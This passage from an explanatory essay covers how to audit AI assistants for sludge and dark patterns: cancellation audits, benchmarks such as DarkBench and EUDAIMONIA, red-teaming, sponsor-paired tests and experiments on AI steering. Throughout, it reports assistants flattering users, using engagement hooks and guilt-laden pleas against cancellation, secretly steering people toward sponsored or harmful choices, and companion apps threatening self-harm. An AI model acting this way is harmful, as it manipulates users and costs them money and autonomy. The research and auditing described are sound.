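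The two auditors disagreed most about Facebook and Spotify. Deleting a Facebook account took one auditor 9 clicks and the other 24, but the first needed more on Spotify. Both went in circles and got out only by trial and error or with a search engine. Because different people did the audits on different dates, it's impossible to tell from the click counts whether the sites had changed or the auditors had taken different wrong turns. Mills and colleagues conclude that click counts alone are not enough to judge a service.

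They also acknowledge cases where the principle fails. Joining a trading or gambling site should perhaps be harder than leaving it, so a ratio of 1 is too lenient there. A service can also raise its ratio by making sign-up tedious. LinkedIn scores well partly because new members have to enter details of their employment. The team suggests a ceiling, so that beyond a certain point a longer sign-up would not justify a longer exit. eBay, by contrast, looks worse than it is because it doesn't ask for details like the user's address until she tries to do something, such as delete her account.

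Joining Amazon Prime took four clicks and leaving took six, so a step count would show little difference. But the cancellation pages emphasized what the customer would lose and repeatedly offered ways to stay. A conversational assistant could do the same in one reply, without adding a click.

### A worked audit of an assistant

Imagine an assistant with ten million users and a paid plan. An auditor subscribes, which takes four clicks and 40 seconds. A week later she tells the assistant that she wants to cancel. Her scoring sheet for one attempt might look like this (all the figures are invented):

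| What happens | Actions | Seconds | Kind of friction | Psychological cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asks to cancel and has to say why | 2 messages | 25 | Detour | Emotional |
| She declines a discount | 1 message | 20 | Detour | Decision |
| She declines a one-tap "pause" that restarts billing later | 1 message | 20 | Shortcut | Decision |
| The assistant names the wrong settings menu and she searches for the right one | 6 clicks | 60 | Roundabout | Search |
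| She finds the page and presses "cancel" | 2 clicks | 30 | None | None |
| She has to complete a survey before confirming | 4 clicks | 35 | Forced action | Cognitive |

Cancelling takes 12 clicks, four messages and 190 seconds. On clicks alone the ratio is 0.33, and it falls to 0.25 if each message counts as one click. That count understates the friction, because typing a reply takes longer than pressing a button. The auditor should also keep the transcript, because a plea such as "I'll miss our talks" may be the most harmful part of the conversation even though it takes only three seconds to read and would barely change the total.

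For other tasks, the auditor must also check that the request worked. To test memory deletion, she tells the assistant that she is allergic to walnuts, later asks it to forget this, and then requests a cake recipe in a new conversation. If the recipe avoids walnuts and mentions her allergy, the deletion failed, even if the assistant promptly confirmed it. When she opts out of having her chats used for training, she can time the steps and see that the setting has changed. She can't see what the company does with the chats afterwards, so this part of the audit measures only how hard it is to opt out.

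To measure friction in ordinary answers, the auditor writes questions that already contain everything the assistant needs, such as "How many grams are in 6 ounces?" She then times how long it takes to get the answer and get past any questions or offers that come with it. Vaguer questions would make the test unfair, because asking what the user means can save time.

The cost to all users together is the number of seconds lost per use, multiplied by the uses per person and the number of people. With invented but not outlandish figures, a year looks like this:

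| Task | Seconds needed | Seconds taken | Uses per user | Hours lost by all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a subscription | 40 | 190 | 0.1 | 41,700 |
| Delete a memory | 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 83,300 |
| Refuse use of chats for training | 15 | 75 | 0.2 | 33,300 |
| Reach a human | 60 | 420 | 0.2 | 200,000 |
| Get a plain answer | 30 | 38 | 300 | 6,667,000 |

The total is about seven million hours, or 42 minutes per user, and 95% of it comes from the eight seconds that nobody would complain about. That row is also the least certain. If three of the eight seconds were useful to the person asking, the total would fall by 2.5 million hours, far more than the other rows combined. The auditor should therefore publish her reasons for each "seconds needed" figure with the results.

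Time is also the wrong unit for measuring harm to people who give up. In this example, a million users a year try to cancel. If a tenth of them give up and pay $20 for another month, they lose $2 million, which the table omits. Someone who gives up after ten seconds would also lower the average time if the auditor counted her attempt as finished. Excluding her would be misleading too, because the remaining attempts are the easier ones. The table needs a separate column for the share of attempts that fail.

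### Reaching a human

The same problem is more serious with customer-service chatbots, because their users often already have a complaint. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026) is a general guide to complaint systems for public services, but much of what it describes could happen in a chat window. The common frictions it lists include hidden channels, unknown waiting times and customers having to repeat their story. It recommends asking people from outside the organisation to lodge test complaints and report where they had trouble.

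A tester could tell a shop's chatbot that the shop has charged her twice and ask to speak to a person. She would count the messages before the chatbot hands her over, and note whether it mentions a phone number or email address. Once a person answers, she would compare the actual wait with the promised one and count how many times she has to explain the double charge again.

She should also keep her own record of whether the money came back. An audit at Revenue NSW, the state's tax office, found that customers believed their complaints were still open when staff had already marked them resolved. A chatbot's operator could make the same mistake on a larger scale by counting every abandoned chat as a solved problem. A low number of complaints wouldn't show that the chatbot is free of sludge. The guide lists both increases and decreases in complaints as possible effects, since frustrated people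 may complain more or may fail to find the form.

Automation can reduce sludge. When TAFE NSW, a public training provider, let people choose a category for their complaint, its system could send a quarter of complaints straight to the right team. But the guide also cites evidence that contact with a human makes people feel more fairly treated and more satisfied with the outcome. So for a disputed bill, a quick route to a person is worth testing even if the chatbot usually gives the right answer.

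### What changes when the path is a conversation

Most visitors to a website see roughly the same buttons, yet two careful auditors still counted 9 and 24 clicks. An assistant has no fixed path. It may respond to "cancel my plan" with a link but to "I don't want to pay for this any more" with sympathy and a discount, and the same words may get a different reply an hour later.

The auditor therefore has to repeat each task many times and vary the wording. She also needs accounts with different histories, because an assistant that remembers its users can personalise the friction. It might offer a discount to someone who often asks about saving money and make a sentimental appeal to someone who has mentioned being lonely. Mills and colleagues note that their new accounts may not have shown them what long-standing users experience. The difference between new and long-standing users could be much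 larger with an assistant that can draw on a year of conversations.

Suppose the auditor tries the five tasks with six wordings on four kinds of account, and repeats each combination five times. That makes 600 attempts and, at the times in the table above, about 27 hours of conversation. The 120 cancellations would also require 120 paid subscriptions, which would cost $2,400 at $20 each. A regulator or consumer group could afford this, though sampling error will still hide small differences between wordings or accounts.

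The results should show the spread as well as the average. If 27 out of 30 attempts to cancel take 100 seconds and three take 1,000, the mean is 190 seconds, although no attempt took close to that time. The mean is the right figure for calculating the total hours lost, but a user wants to know that she has a one-in-ten chance of being stuck for about a quarter of an hour. One team in the OECD programme reported ranges instead of averages because the time needed to fill in a form varied so much among people who had trouble living independently.

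The auditor should also report each kind of account separately, in case lonely users get the appeals and everyone else gets a link.

### When friction helps

One objection is that some friction is good for people. The Queensland Government's examples are a second security check at login, a cooling-off period after a large purchase and a pop-up that makes someone pause before committing to a decision. Chan and Wong add reminders, which interrupt people but help them do what they meant to do. An assistant that always gave the fastest answer might also leave its users with less practice at thinking for themselves.

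*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested this last possibility with 24 people. Each participant wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one alone, one with ordinary ChatGPT and six with chatbots that the researchers had made harder to use. Two of the six required more work from participants, who had to write a prompt of at least 20 words or draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. Two others limited access to the reply, either blurring it unless participants held down four keys or hiding it again after 15 seconds. The last two changed the reply itself, giving a single sentence or only questions.

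All six made the task slower and more demanding, and made people feel more strongly that the writing was theirs. With ordinary ChatGPT the task took 3.15 minutes on average. The question-only chatbot added almost three minutes but also had the largest effect on memory. Later in the same session, participants tried to reproduce what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored an average of 0.38 after using ordinary ChatGPT, 0.78 after the question-only chatbot and 0.88 after writing alone. Writing alone was also faster, on average, than using any of the six.

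The same friction helped some people and hindered others. One participant found the questions useful for critical thinking, while another had already settled on an argument and just wanted supporting material. People also found ways around the rules. One met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, which added effort but no thought. Several participants wanted to be able to switch the friction on and off.

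These results cover short writing tasks in a session of about an hour, so they don't show whether such friction preserves people's skills over months. They do show a weakness in counting steps. Participants sent an average of 6.04 messages to the one-sentence chatbot and 2.13 to ordinary ChatGPT. An auditor who counted messages would rate the first as nearly three times as obstructive, even though people were better at recognising their own sentences after using it.

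To separate protection from obstruction, an auditor can ask the provider what a step is meant to prevent and then check whether it does, since a well-intended step can still fail. Galassi and Owers report that agencies sometimes make a form difficult in order to keep out ineligible applicants, and that this makes it harder for everyone without necessarily reducing the risk.

A five-second confirmation before an assistant deletes its memory of a user takes 1,000 users a total of 83 minutes. If it reduces accidental deletions from four in 1,000 to one, and each accident takes an hour to repair, it saves three hours and is worth keeping. A second confirmation that prevents no further accidents wastes another 83 minutes. The company could test whether a confirmation prevents accidents by removing it for some users, but it would need about 4,300 deletions with the confirmation and as many without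 it to detect the difference reliably.

An outsider can't run that experiment but can look at which choices have added friction. If the assistant asks "are you sure?" before a user cancels but never before she upgrades to a more expensive plan, the question is less likely to be there to protect her. This isn't proof, because some choices are harder to reverse than others. The wording of the step is also evidence. "This will erase 14 saved facts and can't be undone" gives the user information she can use to decide, while "I'll forget everything we've shared" mostly makes her feel guilty.

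Cooling-off periods need the same scrutiny. Several of the services that Mills and colleagues audited waited before deleting an account, and the team could not tell whether the delay helped or harmed users. They cite research on gambling sites, which have exploited delays by processing deposits faster than withdrawals. A 30-day wait could protect someone who deletes her AI companion in a moment of anger, as long as the company stops charging her and using her chats from the first day.

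## Scripted tests and red-teaming of assistants

A scripted test is much faster than a sludge audit because it needs only the model behind the assistant, while an audit requires someone to work through each task in the real product. The tester sends the model a fixed set of prompts, and people or an automated grader label each reply. The result is a rate, such as the share of replies that flatter the user. Because the prompts stay the same, anyone can repeat the test on a later model.

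The rate applies to those prompts, which may be nothing like what people normally type. To turn it into a prevalence, the tester has to weight each kind of prompt by how often users send it:

prevalence = Σ (share of conversations of kind i) × (rate for kind i)

The weight a test gives to each kind of message can change which model ranks worse. Suppose model A misbehaves in reply to 60% of messages that express loneliness and 5% of shopping questions, while model B does so for 30% and 10%. In a test with equal numbers of each, A looks worse, at 32.5% against 20%. But if only 2% of real messages express loneliness and the rest are about shopping, A misbehaves in reply to 6.1% of them and B to 10.4%. Outside testers rarely know the real proportions, because providers hold most of the records of what people ask.

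Red-teamers, by contrast, change the prompts as they go and keep only the worst replies. Ten alarming transcripts show that a behaviour is possible and give some idea of what triggers it. They can't show how common it is, because the testers chose prompts to provoke bad replies and discarded the harmless ones. A tester who works twice as long will probably find more incidents in the same model.

### DarkBench and DarkBench+

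Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, combined the two approaches by using prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and counting every reply. They wrote some prompts by hand, had language models generate more in the same style and reviewed the results. The final set had 660 prompts in six categories. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three automated graders, from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, labelled all 9,240 replies.

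| Category | What the prompts do | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Ask the model to reword an opinion, to see if it changes the meaning | 79% |
| User retention | Ask for friendship or emotional support | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Ask for harmful text, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Ask about the model's personality, values or preferences | 35% |
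| Brand bias | Ask which chatbot or AI company is best | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Put forward a conspiracy theory and invite agreement | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 61% (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B). All 14 models are now old.

Some of these rates are less informative than they seem. In one retention prompt, the user has had an awful day, has nobody to talk to and would like a friend to chat with. The graders decided whether the reply tried to foster a sense of friendship. A kind answer could easily count as a dark pattern, so the 77% partly measures how often models do what a lonely person asks. The sycophancy rate may understate the problem, because declining to agree that the Earth is flat is easy, and a model that does so might still take the woman's side against her sister every time.

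Three people also labelled 1,680 of the replies, and each grader agreed with them on 86–89% of the labels. Raw agreement is misleadingly high when a behaviour is rare, because the people and the grader both mostly answer "no". Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa as well, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.90 for harmful generation but only 0.44 to 0.49 for brand bias. On sycophancy, the Gemini grader agreed with people on 89% of labels, but its kappa was 0.27.

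The rates also depend heavily on whose labels the researchers use. With an alternative set of labels in the paper's appendix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rate is 16% instead of 30%, and its rate of sneaking is 36% instead of 84%.

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten categories, 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and nearly 40 models from 2025 or earlier. The new category closest to diffuse harm is "asymmetry abuse", in which a model exploits a user's admitted ignorance to steer them towards a choice that benefits the developer or someone else. Its average rate was 17.8%. "Substantive evasion", which means appearing to answer while avoiding the question, averaged 37.9%. Two other categories cover misleading arguments in the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

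Three graders decided each label by majority vote. The average rate in English was 28.9%, with Claude Opus 4 lowest at 11.7% and Gemma 3 27B highest at 43.6%. The team excluded replies in which a model refused on safety grounds. Excluding them can make a cautious model look worse. If a model refuses 60 out of 100 harmful requests and responds harmfully to ten, its rate is 10% with the refusals included and 25% without them.

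The fall from 48% to 28.9% looks like progress, but much of it may come from the change of test. Both teams tested Llama 3 70B, an open model whose published weights stay the same:

| Category | DarkBench | DarkBench+ (English) |
|---|---|---|
| User retention | 97% | 65% |
| Sneaking | 90% | 71% |
| Harmful generation | 68% | 31% |
| Anthropomorphism | 60% | 0% |
| Brand bias | 26% | 18% |
| Sycophancy | 24% | 5% |
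| Average of the six | 61% | 32% |

The same model's average almost halved with different prompts and graders. User retention and sneaking were the most common behaviours in both tests, so the results are more consistent on which behaviours are common than on how common they are.

### A taxonomy of 37 patterns

Both tests can only find the behaviours their designers thought to include. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, list 37 patterns that could occur in a chatbot. The team started from hundreds of existing lists of dark patterns in other technologies and kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots. They then worked out how each might appear there, looked for early examples and grouped the patterns into five areas:

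- exploiting the user's data and memories, for example by sharing data by default
- misleading the user, as when a chatbot claims to be a therapist
- prolonging use beyond what the user intended
- creating a false emotional connection, for instance by simulating vulnerability
- pressing the user to spend money.

The taxonomy does not report how often each pattern occurs because it has no total number of conversations to compare against. It includes a pattern if there is one example, or even a good argument that the pattern could occur, however rare it may be. The examples come from published cases and from prompts the team tried, and Joshi and colleagues warn that the same prompt may get a different reply another time.

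The list is more useful for finding gaps in other tests. DarkBench has no category for default data sharing, obstacles to deleting an account or pressured selling. The first two mostly involve settings and menus, so an auditor has to look for them in the product. The taxonomy also includes unintended patterns, since a model can learn manipulative behavior in training. A search for incriminating instructions is therefore less likely to succeed.

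### Tests drawn from real conversations

*EUDAIMONIA* takes its test messages from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access. The aim was to find messages that had led ChatGPT to break one of the paper's rules for social behaviour, such as those against flattering the user, inventing a life story or using hooks to prolong a conversation. Automated graders reduced about 561,000 casual opening messages in English to 1,047 candidates, and removing duplicates and errors left 322. Language models rewrote other real messages to make violations more likely, which added 647.

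Three older models then answered all 969 messages. If any model broke one of the nine rules in reply to a message, that rule became a check for that message. This produced 3,147 checks.

This selection makes the test efficient, but its failure rates don't measure how common violations are in ordinary use. The graders kept only about one casual message in 540. They surely missed some violations, but a model that fails 14% of the checks misbehaves in far fewer than 14% of ordinary chats.

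The researchers also built a second test from 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one broke a rule. The newest of the 26 models they tested came out in September 2026:

| Model | Checks failed, first reply | Opening messages with a violation | Checks failed, longer conversations | Longer conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 32.2% | 20.1% | 38.9% |
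| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 40.7% | 24.0% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 53.1% | 42.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 78.6% |

Grok's figure is 14% or 39%, depending on what the researchers count. Either is a large improvement on Grok 3, which was released 19 months earlier and failed 67.3% of the first-reply checks. Companies could have trained their September models on the opening messages, which became public in May 2026. But the researchers have withheld the longer conversations, and these four models rank in the same order on them.

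Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks overall than Opus 4.7, but its failure rate was 16.3 percentage points higher on the rule that an assistant should say it is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person.

The main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other (86.7% against 88.9%). It did worse on some of the behaviours that matter most for diffuse harm. In a second check, two people agreed about flattery 90% of the time, but the grader agreed with them only 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of the replies for engagement hooks, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 49.3% of the same replies. The choice of grader still hardly affected the ranking of the models.

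The researchers also reworded 18 of the messages in three ways each, keeping the meaning, and compared six models' replies to the old and new wordings. The verdict changed in 71 of the 324 comparisons (22%), but the overall violation rate hardly moved because 36 violations disappeared and 35 new ones appeared. Some of the changes may reflect ordinary variation between replies.

The longer conversations stop at five turns, each consisting of a message and its reply. For some models, even this length changes the results. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 30.8% of the first-reply checks but 64.7% of those in the longer conversations, partly because each of those checks covers several replies. The earlier replies in these conversations are ChatGPT's originals, so the test doesn't show how a conversation would have gone if the tested model had written every reply. The researchers describe the violations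 as precursors of harm and say that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

### Simulated users

Testers can get longer conversations without recruiting anyone by having a second language model play the user. They give this model a character and a situation, and it exchanges messages with the assistant.

In a small test, *EUDAIMONIA* continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges and checked each rule that the opening message might lead the model to break. The model broke the rule in later replies in 82% of cases where its first reply had broken it, and in 46% of cases where its first reply had not. A test that stops after one reply therefore misses many violations.

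A simulation could in principle cover a year. A tester might write a character based on the woman with the sister, run 52 weekly sessions with an assistant that remembers earlier ones, and then repeat the year with a version trained to be less agreeable. The tester could measure how often each version takes the character's side, and whether it does so more as its memory of old quarrels grows. The tester could also safely try a version that might badly harm a real person. Mitchell and colleagues point to simulations of this kind used to study chatbots that reinforce delusions.

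But the second model is only predicting how a real woman would react. If the simulated woman stops phoning her sister in week 30, that prediction could be based on a cliché about lonely people. Mitchell and colleagues note that most simulations cover only a few sessions and that longer ones tend to drift into unrealistic situations. Characters based on demographic profiles can turn into stereotypes, and models have difficulty keeping a character consistent while letting her life change in ordinary ways. A real woman might make up with her sister at a wedding and never mention the quarrel again. Simulations are also unlikely to reveal harms that are absent from the model's training data.

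A simulation gives better evidence about the assistant than about the user. A tester can partly check the simulated user by comparing its messages with real ones, for example on length, how often users disagree with the assistant and when they leave. A match would not show that the simulated user changes over a year as a real one would. Replaying real messages, as in *EUDAIMONIA*, avoids invented reactions, but then the user can't react to the assistant's new replies.

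### Changing only the sponsor, the brand or the buyer

A paired test can show whether an assistant steers people towards a product, even if the tester doesn't know what it ought to recommend. The tester sends the same request twice with one detail changed, such as the sponsor. Suppose an assistant recommends brand A's running shoes in 55% of answers when A is the sponsor and in 47% when B is. If nothing else changed and there are enough answers to rule out chance, the sponsorship caused the eight-point difference, whichever shoes are better.

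*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle a conflict between a user's interests and a sponsor's. In one test, the model had mild instructions to favour a sponsor and could recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. These rates show how readily the models follow such an instruction, but not whether any company gives one.

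*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats these experiments on twelve models. A user's short request for a comparison table removed the preference for the sponsor in every model, presumably because the table put the two prices side by side. The request did not solve the problem of sponsored products that are themselves harmful. The replication also revealed three details that the original paper did not specify and that could make the test fail silently, so anyone comparing results needs the exact prompts and code.

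Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect an assistant's answers as much as a sponsor can. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, swapping inconspicuous synonyms in the prompt changed how often models mentioned a brand by up to 78 percentage points. A tester who changes the sponsor's name and rewords a sentence at the same time can't tell which change had the effect. Testers should also try many wordings, since a result from one may not hold for another.

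Results are harder to interpret when a test changes the buyer, because a good adviser should treat a student and a surgeon differently. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) compared shopping questions with and without a buyer profile. For fashion, sport and travel, the models' web searches included a word about price in 86–96% of cases with two of the profiles, but in only 25–46% without a profile. A search for cheap shoes may match what the buyer wants, or it may rest on a stereotype. Another audit, cited in *Persona Conditioning*, found that models recommended different universities and neighbourhoods depending on the user's stated identity, and that their explanations obscured this.

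Assistants can favour certain brands even when no sponsor is involved. The same study of popular brands found that models favoured them just as strongly with web search on as with it off. This suggests that the preference comes from training and persists even when the model can look up alternatives.

Most of these tests use the API, which software developers use to reach a model, and the API's answers can differ from what the public sees. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each of their questions to ChatGPT's public website and, a fraction of a second later, to its API. On average, only 12% of the websites cited in either answer appeared in both, and the figure for Gemini was 15%. Testers using the API can also set the instructions and the sponsor, which only the company controls in the public product.

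Companies' claims about their advertising are difficult to check. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI states that ads in ChatGPT appear separately below the answer and do not influence it. An auditor could compare free accounts, which may show ads, with paid accounts that don't, but the two may also run different models, so differences in their answers might not be due to advertising.

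A cooperative advertiser would make a better test possible. A shoe shop could switch its campaign on and off on randomly chosen days while an auditor asks the same questions every day. If the answers named the shop more often on campaign days, the advertising would be influencing them. The auditor would need many answers, though. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues made 351 requests to each system they studied. With 351 independent answers from campaign days and another 351 from other days, the auditor could reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 29% in the share of answers naming the shop, but would usually miss the favoured shop's rise from 20% to 24%.

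### What red-teaming does well

Red-teaming doesn't require random assignment, access to private conversations or users. Testers can start as soon as a model can answer and finish before the company releases it, whereas an experiment on users exposes some of them to the model's flaws. Red-teaming is also far more efficient than sampling conversations for finding rare but severe harms.

Suppose a companion app threatens to harm itself in one out of 10,000 goodbyes, almost always after the user has said she has nobody else. A tester who sampled ordinary goodbyes would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one threat. If the rate after that remark is one in ten, a tester who thinks of trying it needs only 29 attempts for the same chance. Automated searches can help testers find such remarks. *EUDAIMONIA* cites work by Chowdhury and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning (training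 by trial and reward) to produce realistic prompts that bring out rare behaviour, such as a model claiming to have a human body.

The tester can then look for the cause. She removes the remark about being alone and the threats stop. She puts it back but deletes the app's instruction to "express how much you value the user", and the threats stop again. An engineer then has a transcript, the remark that triggers the threats and an instruction to change. A statistic such as "engagement hooks rose by 0.4 points" might take weeks to trace to a cause, and a manager could more easily dismiss it.

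Testing even this kind of repair requires knowing how often the threat occurred before the change. If it occurred in one out of ten attempts, five clean attempts after the change are weak evidence, because that would happen 59% of the time without any repair. About 29 clean attempts in a row would be reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen. The tester should also vary the wording, because verdicts flipped easily in *EUDAIMONIA*.

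### A harm that exists only as a rate

Bias towards the favoured shop, which the assistant names in 24% of answers where a neutral one would name it in 20%, is much harder to detect by red-teaming. A red-teamer who asks 20 shopping questions has a 98.8% chance of getting at least one recommendation of the shop from the neutral assistant and a 99.6% chance from the biased one. Getting a recommendation is therefore almost no evidence of which assistant she has.

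Asking for more serious incidents doesn't solve this. After a few hundred questions, she would probably find an answer in which the shop is plainly a bad choice. But the neutral assistant makes mistakes too, and she would probably find a similar transcript from it after a slightly longer search. Her evidence would be the difference in search times, which is a rate, and a poor one because it also depends on her skill.

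Red-teamers could look for causes instead of bad answers. Someone inside the company might find an instruction to favour the shop, which would be better evidence than thousands of answers. This is a good reason to give red-teamers access to instructions and training data. But it doesn't help outsiders, and there may be no such instruction if the assistant favours the shop because it is well known in the training data.

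Red-teamers can also suggest what to measure. For example, a tester might notice that the assistant mentions a particular shop whenever a user says she is in a hurry. Someone can then check this hypothesis with a paired test on a few thousand questions. Without that hint, researchers might average over all questions and dilute the effect until it is undetectable.

Fixing the tilt also differs from fixing the threats. A neutral assistant would have made most of the same recommendations of the shop, so banning the shop would hurt the buyers it suits best. Correcting the transcripts that a red-teamer hands over would leave millions of other answers unchanged. The engineers need to lower the rate at which the assistant recommends the shop from 24% to 20%, which they can't do by correcting individual answers.

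## Single-session experiments with users

A scripted test can show that an assistant recommends a sponsor's running shoes more often, but not whether anyone buys them as a result. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, let each person talk to one version for a few minutes to an hour, and compare what the groups then choose or believe. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the assistant. Most of these experiments also check whether participants noticed the influence.

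### Steering a choice

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which participants made a hypothetical choice between two products with help from a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers instructed the assistant to steer participants subtly towards one product, and varied which one. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other product. When asked, 39% said they had not noticed any steering. The steering also worked on those who had noticed it, though less strongly.

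The choice was real for the 2,012 regular e-book readers whom Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited to pick a Kindle book to keep. The researchers marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average, and a reader who ignored sponsorship would pick one about 20% of the time. They assigned each participant to one of five versions:

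| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The labels had no significant effect on what people chose.

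It is less clear whether the steering hurt anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. After participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five points in the three persuasion versions. But with about 400 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more in how many kept their book. It also didn't establish whether putting sponsored books first works better in a chat than in a search engine. People who used the chat with neutral descriptions chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time, more than the 20% expected by chance. The rate for the search engine was 22.4%, and the difference between the two, which is about the size of the favoured shop's tilt, was not statistically significant.

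In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to make three hypothetical decisions each, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, of which one was best and the others were harmful in different ways. One tracker, for example, was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help, the second secretly promoted a harmful option, and the third did the same but had a list of psychological tactics to use.

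With the neutral version, 28.3% of financial decisions shifted to a harmful option, including switches from one harmful option to another. The figure was 61.4% with the hidden goal and 59.6% with both the hidden goal and the list of tactics. For emotional decisions, the three figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. Adding the tactics to the hidden goal therefore had no measurable effect. Each group had only about 40 people, and these comparisons treated each person's three decisions as independent. However, the gaps between the neutral version and the other two are large enough to remain significant even if each person's three decisions had always gone the same way.

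### Manipulative cues and how far people move

The tests in the previous section count how often a model does something objectionable, but a model that does so more often does not necessarily have more influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, measured frequency and influence separately, as "propensity" and "efficacy". Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency or pressure to conform. Efficacy is how much more often people change their beliefs or act after talking to the model than after reading static material.

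The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For half of these conversations its instructions also told it to use manipulative cues, and for the other half they told it not to deceive or invent facts. The results for public policy, the only subject on which the researchers counted cues, were:

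| Outcome | Cards | Model with hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Manipulative cues were more than three times as common in the last column, but people's opinions changed hardly any more. The small difference in how many people changed sides was not significant, although a study of this size could easily have missed a true difference of five points. Opinions also changed more than donations did, and the differences in donations could be due to chance.

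On the other subjects, the instruction to manipulate sometimes mattered. Among people who already leaned towards the investment the model was promoting, 49% became much more committed to it with the instruction and 42% without. For supplements, 55% of people switched their preference with the instruction and 41% without, while 46% switched with the cards alone. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so it's impossible to tell whether the cues were responsible. The two measures are therefore related, but the rate of cues is a poor guide to how much people's preferences will change.

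One reason may be that some cues make people harder to persuade. In the policy conversations, participants were less likely to be persuaded when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt because the participant was already resisting. The automated grader is another weakness, since it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

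An assistant with fewer flagged replies than another could still have more influence on users. Results from one country may also not hold in another, since Indian participants responded differently from British and American participants on most measures.

### Suggestions that shift the writer's views

An assistant can influence people without recommending anything. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The suggestions affected the opinions they expressed both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

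Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Their study had 2,582 participants, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, and covered subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants' views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. A control group's views did not shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, and a static list of arguments had less effect than the suggestions.

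About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggestions, and their views shifted too. A company that logged only accepted suggestions would miss the influence on these people. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, offers a possible explanation: suggestions draw attention to certain ideas, which writers then develop in their own words. Its evidence is not strictly causal.

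About three-quarters of participants called the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced. Naaman told Scientific American that informing people of the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

### Appeals at goodbye

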